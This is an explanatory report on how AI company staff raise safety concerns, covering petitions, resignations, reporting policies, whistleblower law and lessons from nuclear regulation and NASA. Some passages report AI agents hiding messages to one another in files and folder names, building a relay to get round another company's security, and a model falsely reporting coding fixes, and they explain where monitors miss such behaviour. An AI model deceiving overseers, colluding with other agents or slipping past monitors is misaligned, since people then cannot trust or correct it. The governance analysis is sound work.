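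About half of the signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Most of those who gave their names had already left an employer they were criticising. This is modest evidence that current employees saw a real risk in being named, though with only four people it could also reflect personal preferences.

### Safety in numbers

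In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394 and credit Wang with the term "pacing".

Employees are safer speaking as a group because an employer can seldom punish everyone. If a company were willing to dismiss three signatories at random, each would face a 23% chance of dismissal if 13 people had signed and a 0.8% chance if 394 had. The first few people to sign a large petition run a higher risk, which organisers can reduce by keeping names private until enough people have joined.

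However, the petition is weaker evidence of free speech than its size suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* lists the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders among the signatories, and says both companies' official accounts endorsed it. The blog gave a 30% chance to a theory that the two companies were behind the petition. Even if they weren't behind it, the signatories were asking a government to act, which is much less awkward than telling a vice-president that her launch is unsafe. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring did raise their concern internally, and they got a discouraging reply.

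As Astral Codex Ten argued, the petition made one subject, slowing down, safer to discuss by showing staff that executives approved of talking about it. But the petition came before the October dismissals, so it isn't evidence that employees still felt free to speak after them.

A large group can also put pressure on its own members, and the people who then most need protection are those who don't go along with it. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Aschenbrenner was one of the few who refused to sign, and he believed this counted against him.

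Most early warnings cannot attract many supporters. Hundreds of people can have an opinion about the pace of AI, but perhaps three know about the six transcripts, and the evaluator would break company rules if she showed them to enough outsiders to form a group. She could ask two colleagues to sign her note. This would make it harder to dismiss her as a lone troublemaker, but it would not stop a manager from punishing all three.

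### Seniority and outside options

Dismissing senior people is riskier for an employer because they have allies and often a public reputation, and their departure makes news. But they also know more secrets and deal with more outsiders, which gives an employer more chances to find a breach. Korbak and Balesni were well-known researchers who by their own account worked with people at the top of the company or on its most sensitive investigation, and Beiermeister was a vice-president, but all three lost their jobs. These are only the cases that reached the newspapers, and nobody has counted the senior employees who objected to something and stayed.

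Other job options probably matter more. If the employee in the earlier example knew she could find a similar job within weeks, she might count punishment as a loss of 200 instead of 300. Her expected loss after the unexplained dismissal would fall from 20.7 to 13.8, below the benefit of 20, so she would speak. Safety researchers can often move to another developer or a nonprofit, although a dismissal for mishandling information may worry the next employer more than one for being difficult.

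Speaking up is far riskier for other frontline staff. A foreign engineer in the United States on an H-1B work visa generally has 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Data annotators at an outside supplier may lose the contract without being dismissed. Famous researchers may have the least to fear, so what they say in public may be a poor measure of a company's openness.

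### Does a resignation mean that nobody listened?

Good outside options also make it easier to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people dissatisfied with an organisation can either complain or leave, and that when leaving is easy, complaints can weaken because those who care most about quality tend to leave first.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and warned that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which carried the Associated Press report. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Their replies are better evidence of whether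 staff can speak at Anthropic than his posts are, because he had already decided to leave and they had jobs to lose. But two is a small number, and what happened to them afterwards would be more important evidence than their replies.

Coxon's resignation does not show that Anthropic ignored him. He may never have raised his concerns, or he may have raised them and received no answer, or a full answer that he thought was wrong. His main complaint was about a race between companies, so a manager could have fully agreed with him and still been unable to stop OpenAI or a Chinese developer from continuing. For a concern like that, a public warning may be a sensible first choice.

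He was one of several to leave publicly that year. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February. One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who published a two-page letter with footnotes. They left for different reasons, so the departures cannot all count as evidence of one failure. Public resignations are also a biased sample, because they leave out employees who raised concerns, got a good answer and stayed.

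Kokotajlo's description of OpenAI in 2024 is closer to evidence that speaking up internally had failed. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that of about 30 people working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI, only about 16 remained. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. That sounds more like futility than fear, although he could not speak for everyone who had left. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about risks, which he linked to communications and lobbying staff gaining influence over what researchers could publish. Stricter review of papers can silence people even if they have never seen a colleague punished. OpenAI replied that it considered rigorous debate about risks crucial.

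Some who left moved to Anthropic or to research groups where they could keep working on safety. But OpenAI had, by Kokotajlo's count, lost nearly half of the people most inclined to notice something like the evaluator's six transcripts, and he thought the beliefs of the remaining majority increasingly determined which views counted as reasonable inside the company.

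## What reporting channels do AI companies offer, and what does the law require?

Employees with a concern need a reporting channel, meaning a defined route such as a line manager, a hotline, a safety committee or a board member. AI companies describe their channels in their own policies. California has required the largest developers to provide a reporting channel since January 2026, and the European Union's whistleblower protections began to cover breaches of its AI Act in August 2026.

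### What five companies offer

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026, separates misconduct, such as fraud or breaking a security rule, from AI safety concerns (OpenAI, 2026). A safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a law. The evaluator could therefore use the policy to report her six transcripts.

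Anthropic has published a narrower policy on suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders who want to flag risks, points out that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has a second, unpublished policy for breaches of law, company policies and its own standards.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have policies but do not publish them. Much of what outsiders know about these policies comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers in July 2026 using public documents and a questionnaire. xAI did not answer the 2026 questionnaire, so its column below relies on earlier answers. In one of these, recorded by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said its policy applied only to xAI employees.

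| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Public | Partly public | Private, with a public code of conduct | Private, with a public summary | Private |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Current and former employees, contractors, suppliers, research partners | Employees and the "extended workforce" | Current and former employees, contractors, suppliers, research partners | Employees |
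| What counts | Misconduct and any good-faith safety concern | Breaches of law or safety policy, and other credible safety concerns | Breaches of the code of conduct and of safety commitments | Breaches of law or safety policy, and other credible safety concerns | Includes imminent threats to public safety |
| Anonymity | Yes, and investigators can reply | Yes, and investigators can reply | No two-way anonymous contact found | Yes, but no two-way contact found | No two-way anonymous contact found |
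| Who investigates | Compliance, with technical experts | Staff who need no management approval | A team rated fairly independent | Staff who need no management approval | A designated role |
| Answer to the reporter | Yes, but no deadline for safety concerns | No deadline found | Little on deadlines | No deadline found | No deadline found |
| Access to the board | Compliance may pass a concern to the safety committee | No separate route for complaints about executives found | Separate route for complaints about executives | No separate route found | No separate route found |
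| Retaliation | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

"Not found" means the institute gave the company no points for that item. The company may offer nothing, or something outsiders cannot see.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team and technical experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation. Compliance tells the reporter when the review ends, but the main policy sets no deadline.

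There is a reasonable case for this design, because people often disagree about safety without anyone having done wrong. It also suits the evaluator's problem, since the vice-president saw only "green" and so lacked information. It would help the evaluator less if the vice-president had read the transcripts and accepted the risk. The missing deadline is a more serious weakness, because the launch is a week away and even the 30 days allowed for misconduct would be too long.

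OpenAI employees may also report to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first, but the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. In its announcement of the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. Talking to journalists or outside research groups is much riskier because they are not authorities, as the October 2026 dismissals suggest. An appendix for the EU describes limited circumstances in which the law may protect public disclosure. In the institute's questionnaire, OpenAI chose the answer that its policy "broadly" protected disclosures to outsiders, a category that included journalists and civil-society groups. It added a note that mentioned only government agencies, which is closer to what the policy says.

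Anthropic lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee has to choose between them before anyone has assessed the problem. The six transcripts are not an emergency and may not breach the policy, which leaves the forum. However, Anthropic describes only the channel for policy breaches as anonymous. In February 2026 the company added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who are unsure.

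Meta told the institute that it was developing another procedure for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its safety framework. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and every report will eventually reach an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This will get warnings to people who can act on them, but it could deter an employee whose complaint is about the Chief AI Officer.

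### Private policies and missing ones

An unpublished policy can still protect the people it covers. Meta says that all its personnel can read its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy. Not publishing a policy mainly disadvantages others: job applicants can't compare it with other companies' policies, former employees may no longer be able to open it, and outsiders can't check it for restrictive terms. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employers' policies, and publication alone would not fix that.

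The institute found no public whistleblowing policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. Z.ai skipped that part of the questionnaire and DeepSeek did not return it, so either company may have a private policy. Mistral, a French developer, says it has both a formal policy and an anonymous channel. Alibaba's code of ethics refers to whistleblower procedures and tells staff to report to a compliance officer. If any of these four companies ignored its own rules, its staff would have little to show a court or a journalist.

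### How outsiders grade the policies

The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 features, drawing on an international standard for whistleblowing systems, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's whistleblower directive. It sorted the features into five groups, which cover channels, protection, investigation, quality control and provisions specific to AI. The overall score is the average of the five group averages:

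Overall score = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + *m*₃ + *m*₄ + *m*₅) / 5

The channels group has eight features and the AI group has four, so each AI feature counts twice as much as each channel feature. Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

The differences between the top three are too small to mean much. OpenAI got 0 for two-way anonymous contact, although its policy says the company can communicate with people who use its Integrity Line while keeping them anonymous. A score of 10 there would raise its overall score to 5.6. But OpenAI also got 10 for both prompt acknowledgement and timely feedback, although its policy gives deadlines only for misconduct. With 10 for anonymous contact and 0 for both acknowledgement and feedback, its overall score would be about 4.8. Google got 10 for each of the four AI features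 but only 9 for the group. With 10 for the group, its overall score would be 5.8, the highest.

Companies scored lowest on quality control. The institute checked whether they track the length of investigations, the rate of retaliation against people who report concerns, and those people's satisfaction, and whether outsiders certify the system. Every company scored zero on all of these. The only points in this category were Meta's 10 for training. The institute gave zero when it had no information, so some companies may measure these things privately.

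A separate letter grade for governance and accountability also reflects each company's legal structure and how it has treated people who speak up. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Independent experts chose these grades without fixed weights for the different kinds of evidence, so Google could almost match Anthropic on its policy and still get a much lower grade.

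The experts criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Some of the evidence against other companies is weaker. For Google, the institute listed a sales employee's claim of retaliation for whistleblowing, but noted that a judge had dismissed it. A large, old company will have collected more such complaints than a small, new one, even if it treats its staff better. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's grade doesn't reflect the October dismissals.

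The institute suggested a more direct test, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its published evidence includes no such survey from any of the nine companies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of the risk governance criteria is "speak-up culture". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%, although a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%.

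"Speak-up culture" is a slightly misleading name for something that researchers measure by reading a company's framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that documents may not reflect practice. A company could raise its score by adding a paragraph about retaliation even if its staff still feared it, and may lose points for putting its reporting rules in a separate policy. The scores are more useful as a record of what companies have promised, because employees can point to a promise when their manager breaks it.

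Agreement between the two ratings would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. Stelling and her co-authors did their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its own assessment of safety frameworks. AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish their policies, supported the institute's research on whistleblowing. These links don't make the scores wrong, but the same omission could affect both ratings.

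### Why a company policy is not enough

AIWI warns that internal policies usually create no enforceable rights. American technology companies typically employ people "at will", so they can dismiss employees for any reason the law does not forbid. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally.

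This does not show that reporting internally is more dangerous than going outside, because nearly everyone may start internally. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally and account for 90% of retaliation cases, their risk relative to that of the others is

(0.90 / 0.95) / (0.10 / 0.05) ≈ 0.47

or about half. But the finding does show why a law that protects only people who go to a regulator would miss most of those who need it.

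### California, Illinois and New York

In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts convened at the request of California's governor, recommended whistleblower protection as a key way to learn more about AI companies, alongside outside evaluation and public reporting. California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI, that September.

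According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI developers (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large developers and have extra duties.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, if someone is injured as a result. Deception by a model can also count if it subverts the developer's controls, occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

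A covered employee may report either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk
- a breach of California's rules for frontier developers, which include a duty to follow their own published safety frameworks.

She needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows one of these. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her own superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to a newspaper or an independent research group.

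Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and the company's actions. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in the report. These requirements go further than OpenAI's own procedure for safety concerns, which sets no deadlines. Even so, a report made just after one quarterly update could take almost three months to reach the board.

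The law also helps employees prove retaliation. An employee who sues must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. It could do this by showing that it had dismissed other people who committed the same breach but had reported nothing.

Developers can partly choose which of their promises are legally binding. Anthropic treats its Frontier Compliance Framework as its framework for SB 53 and its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. An employee who reports a breach of the compliance framework is therefore reporting a possible breach of state law. If the breach is only of the scaling policy, she probably has to rely on Anthropic's own ban on retaliation, unless the breach also creates a catastrophic danger. A sensible reason for keeping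 two documents is that a company would make fewer voluntary promises if it could be fined for breaking any of them.

Illinois copied much of this law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 315 also requires an anonymous channel and monthly updates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger duties on internal reporting among the act's distinctive features. According to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*, the act gives individuals no new right to sue. It does amend the state's existing Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation against people who report breaches in good faith, so an employee would probably sue under that law.

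Sources differ on whether New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, enacted in December 2025, protects whistleblowers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* includes whistleblower protection among the obligations that California, Illinois and New York all impose, but the Future of Life Institute cites only the Californian and Illinois laws for such protection. The difference may matter little in practice, because section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects workers who tell a supervisor or public body about a practice that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers former employees and some independent contractors, and the danger need not be catastrophic.

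### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors anywhere in the United States who report AI-related breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. They could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and employment contracts could not take away these rights.

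This would reach more people than SB 53 and would not require the danger to be catastrophic. After Illinois acted, Crowell & Moring wrote that federal AI legislation was unlikely in the near term. If Congress does not pass a bill before its current term ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### European law

From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extended the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of that act. The directive works through national laws, so an employee's exact remedies depend on the country where she works.

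The directive protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, shareholders and people who help someone to report. Organisations with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. People may also report directly to a public authority. They can disclose their concerns publicly if nobody takes appropriate action in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to an authority is likely to be ineffective or expose them to retaliation. If someone suffers harm at work after reporting, the employer must prove that the harm had nothing to do with the report.

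The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can ask them further questions without learning who they are. An employee in San Francisco can also report, but may find it hard to use European employment protections against an American employer.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 8.3, they should promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include leaders who set the right tone, staff who can challenge decisions, anonymous surveys showing that employees feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it, reporting channels that people use, and annual notices to workers about the whistleblower policy.

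This is the closest any of these rules comes to addressing psychological safety. The examples are only indicators, so a signatory that never surveyed its staff would not automatically break the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### Testing the coverage on three people

The evaluator, the programme manager who shortened her finding to a line in the risk register, and a contractor might all know about the same six transcripts, but they would not all have the same protection if they reported them.

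| Rule | Evaluator | Programme manager | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Covered | Covered | Covered, but sometimes expected to tell her own employer first |
| California's SB 53 | Probably covered | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| EU directive, for work in the EU | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The evaluator tests models for dangerous behaviour, so she is probably a covered employee under SB 53, but her concern may not qualify. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that lies about six software repairs falls far short of that threshold. She might argue that it still poses such a risk because a model that hides small things could also hide an escape from its developer's control, but six ambiguous transcripts are weak evidence for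 that.

She would have a better argument in Paris. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the directive covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as well as conduct that breaks it. If the company launched the model without investigating its false reports, she could reasonably suspect that it had failed in that duty. A court might not agree, but she doesn't have to be right as long as she had reasonable grounds.

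Whether SB 53 covers the programme manager depends on what "managing" risk means. She assigns a severity to each problem, which sounds like managing risk, but a company lawyer could argue that she only manages a schedule. The question would become urgent if a vice-president told her to change an amber status to green. California law forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but an internal status line about coding tests probably doesn't count. She could still raise a concern under OpenAI's policy, which covers gaps in launch processes.

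She has another reason to hesitate, because she made the error herself when she changed 6 of 120 transcripts to 6 of 400. These laws forbid punishing her for a report, but not for an error that the report reveals. A company that wants to hear about such errors has to decide for itself how leniently to treat them.

Contractors have the least certain protection. Suppose a contractor works for an outside supplier in Kenya and sees a model give dangerous medical advice while labelling its answers. OpenAI's policy covers its "extended workforce", but under it she is supposed to report misconduct to her own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. Her employer may not want to upset its biggest customer. SB 53 protects the developer's own employees, and xAI said in 2025 that its policy did too. The EU directive treats early cancellation of a contract as retaliation,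 but that is little help to someone who works outside the EU for a supplier that can stop giving her tasks.

### Concerns about lawful conduct

All three people would be safer if the company had clearly broken a law. Much of what worries AI staff is legal, as the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter complained. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting reports of danger even where no rule exists, but only if the danger is catastrophic and only for certain employees. It would probably not have covered the testers who thought GPT-4o was slightly off, or the OpenAI employees who wanted to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account.

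Lawmakers have reasons to limit which objections the law protects. If it protected every objection to a product, employers would struggle to dismiss an underperforming employee who had once criticised a launch, and courts would have to decide technical disputes that experts can't settle. New York's standard of a "substantial and specific danger" excludes minor disagreements without requiring mass casualties. An AI company could also promise in its employment contracts to protect all safety concerns raised in good faith, and its staff could then enforce that promise.

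Better protection against retaliation might have made little difference to the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring, since they spoke up without it. The monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires could have helped them more. If their complaint had qualified and they had used the anonymous process, the company would have had to show its directors both the warning and the executives' reply.

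## Which arrangements help a concern arrive and get an answer?

Most of the laws and policies described so far help people who have already decided to report. They would have done little for the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in May 2026, because its members needed to know that what they saw mattered and whom to call. Other arrangements help with the remaining steps between noticing a problem and getting an answer. OpenAI has begun to use a few of these. The rest come from nuclear regulation, spaceflight, aviation, hospitals and the law, and no AI developer seems to have published a trial of them.

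| Arrangement | Step it helps with | Use in AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Automated alerts | Noticing, passing on | Running at OpenAI |
| Severity triggers | Judging | OpenAI was developing them in August 2026 |
| Named owners and decision rights | Passing on, deciding | OpenAI was defining them in August 2026 |
| Differing opinion procedure | Deciding and answering | Borrowed from nuclear regulation |
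| Independent technical authority | Deciding | Borrowed from spaceflight |
| Protected near-miss reports | Telling | Borrowed from aviation |
| Information escrow | Telling | A nonprofit offers it to technology workers |
| Leaders who ask and answer | Telling, answering | Tested in hospitals and other workplaces |

### OpenAI's new escalation rules

The Hugging Face break-in followed several sightings that never reached the right people. After the break-in, OpenAI began extending its existing plan for AI safety incidents with a protocol for misalignment, which here means that a model does things its developers did not intend.

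The protocol starts with severity triggers, which list the behaviours that staff must escalate and the response each level of severity requires. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and getting round another company's security controls. An employee who finds agents leaving notes for one another would then only need to recognise unauthorised coordination, which is much easier than deciding whether the behaviour is ordinary reward hacking.

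The protocol will also name the teams that must join a response and the people who may take the important decisions, including pausing or ending a run, isolating systems, telling outsiders who may be affected, and approving a restart. Naming who approves a restart could matter a good deal, because somebody who has to approve it in her own name has a reason to ask other teams what they have seen. Such a person might have heard about the message board before the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

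Much of this was still a plan when OpenAI published it on 26 August 2026. The company was developing the triggers, and it said the protocol would define the owners and decision rights. Its automated alerts were further along.

### What alerts add, and what they miss

OpenAI's monitors check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards. The company aims to notify research and security staff within 30 minutes of a flag. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity.

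An alert goes out at any time, including holiday weekends, reaches security staff without a team lead summarising it first, and does not require anyone to have the courage to raise a concern. The 30-minute rule also protects the on-call engineer, who no longer has to justify halting an expensive run on weak evidence.

Two 30-minute periods add up to an hour, which may be too slow. On 26 May, agents asked Hugging Face to create a new repository, and 39 minutes later they were sending a Google search through a relay they had built on the site. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. The company said in its blog post that it eventually wanted severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no person involved.

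The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose that 20 severe alerts arrive in a week and one of them is real. If responders can dismiss 70% of the false ones in time, they will pause work unnecessarily about six times (19 × 0.3 = 5.7). If better tools let them dismiss 90%, the number of unnecessary pauses falls to about two. A team under pressure to keep its runs going could also reach 90% by checking less carefully, but it might then dismiss the real alert. OpenAI has not published how many severe alerts it receives, how many turn out to be false, or how often staff have paused a run.

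Monitors might well have flagged the evaluator's six transcripts, since cheating and deception are on the list. But copying answers on a coding test is common and does not breach a critical security boundary, so the alert would probably not have been severe. Someone would still have had to read it and decide that the false reports mattered.

A monitor can also miss a new version of an old problem. In May the agents left messages in files, but in July they put them in the names of folders. A monitor that looked for suspicious files would have missed the July messages. OpenAI's monitors are less brittle because they read the model's reasoning, though this helps only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

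Monitoring a model's actions would miss other concerns. Two employees told executives that their monitoring was too weak, which no monitor would have detected. Nor would a monitor have detected that a programme manager had entered the wrong number in a risk register. It might also have missed a model's flattering tone, because nobody had defined that as a problem. OpenAI says the protocol will cover what employees notice as well as what monitors detect, but it has published no time limit for responding to employees. It would make sense to apply the 30-minute rule to any behaviour on the severe list, whether a person or a monitor spotted it. Otherwise, a report from someone who sees agents breaking into a server could wait longer for a response than an automated alert.

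### Formal dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Better alerts will not help if managers have already heard a concern and rejected it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a procedure for such cases since 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. *Stifling Dissent*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains how it works.

An employee or contractor who disagrees with a settled NRC position can submit a "differing professional opinion". She must first try to resolve the matter informally or explain why she hasn't. The programme's manager then sets up a panel, normally of three people with relevant expertise who work outside the chains of command involved. One of them is supposed to come from a list she supplies. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her, reads documents, interviews staff and reports to a senior official,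 who decides. An employee who loses can appeal to the agency's top career official, and can ask the NRC to publish the case. She can also use a surrogate, who passes messages between her and the panel without revealing her name.

In 2006 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a shorter procedure, called non-concurrence, that lets staff object to a draft before it becomes final. From 2010 to 2018, staff used non-concurrence almost 15 times a year on average and the existing, longer procedure a little over three times a year.

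The procedures can lead to changes. In 2019 the NRC first rejected an employee's dissent about reactor fuel, then clarified its policies and processes after he appealed. Its executive director for operations thanked him in writing. The right of appeal was essential because the first official's decision was at least partly wrong.

The longer procedure has been very slow, with most cases between 2005 and 2013 taking 200 to 300 days. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review of both procedures for the NRC, collected more than 400 complaints and suggested fixes. People who had submitted dissents complained mainly about whether the procedures worked, while those who decided the cases complained mainly about how long they took. Harrison called reconciling these two concerns the project's biggest challenge.

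In March 2026 the NRC shortened its targets for reviewing staff dissents. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), it now aims to finish a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days instead of 135, and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 instead of the usual 59. Staff who review a dissent will work on nothing else until they finish. They will check whether the NRC has dealt with the same issue before, and rank each dissent by its importance for safety to decide how much work it deserves. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days, though that speed doesn't show that the decisions were good.

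Ranking dissents is sensible, since the NRC should not spend six months on a trivial dispute. But the dissenter may be arguing that everyone else has underrated the problem. If the person who ranks her dissent shares the majority's view, it will get only a quick review. At an AI company, the same could happen to the evaluator's finding, because the risk register already lists it as "low". A second person could rank the finding without seeing the first ranking, and the company could do a full review whenever the two rankings differ.

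Even the new targets would be too slow for a launch that is a week away, unless the company delays the launch. At the time of Harrison's review, an NRC official could sign a disputed document before the review of the dispute had finished if there was a "compelling reason". Harrison recommended that the official first consult the office that runs the procedure. An AI company would need a similar rule, since executives can easily treat a competitor's release date as a compelling reason.

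### Do dissenters suffer for it?

POGO reports that every dissenter who answered a 2016 NRC survey said that using the longer procedure had led to negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings, but there may have been only one respondent. Lochbaum obtained a copy of a page that the NRC had blacked out, and *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018) uses its percentages to estimate that about nine people answered the 2013 version. In 2016 every figure was either 0% or 100%, as it would be if only one person had answered. When the NRC refused to release the figures, it described the surveyed group as "very small".

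Surveys of the whole agency, which usually had response rates of nearly 80%, are more informative. In 2015 only 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* adds that only 15% would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion. Some of the others may have preferred to talk to their manager, which the NRC wants people to try first.

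The procedure also had a poor reputation among senior staff. Troy Pruett, who oversaw reactor projects in one NRC region, submitted a dissent and later complained that executives had compared such dissents to "nuclear bombs". If an organisation treats dissent as an attack, staff will probably not submit it unless they are very brave or close to retirement.

### Independent engineers at NASA

The NRC's procedure starts when somebody objects. After losing the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA tried to make objecting part of its organisational structure. Foam had struck the shuttle's wing at launch, and engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but the mission's managers did not obtain them. All seven astronauts died when the shuttle broke up on its return.

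The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent technical engineering authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver, meaning permission to fly without meeting a requirement. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for the shuttle's costs or schedule. Until then, the shuttle programme had to launch on time and could also waive its own technical requirements. NASA appointed Admiral Walter Cantrell to the new role in August 2004, and the task group that checked NASA's preparations for flying again concluded that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to SpaceRef.

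A technical authority with this power puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. In an AI company, the evaluator might belong to a group outside the launch organisation, and the vice-president would need that group's consent to release a model that had failed a test. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, and the board committee that can delay a release has little direct contact with the transcripts.

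NASA's system came under strain twenty years later, when Boeing's Starliner capsule had propulsion faults while taking two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. NASA's Commercial Crew Program and Boeing leaned towards bringing the astronauts home in it. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes the investigators' finding that technical authorities and other groups felt their input was "undervalued or ignored". More senior officials had to step in to ensure that engineers did more analysis before the final decision. Having a formal role did not stop people from thinking that objections were futile. One person told the investigators that colleagues had asked, "Why bother?" because the man in charge was "driving in one direction".

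According to Scientific American, staff also felt overwhelmed by the number of meetings, and those outside the programme and Boeing felt particularly excluded. More meetings may give managers the impression that everyone has had a say, even if people only discuss how to carry out a decision managers have already made.

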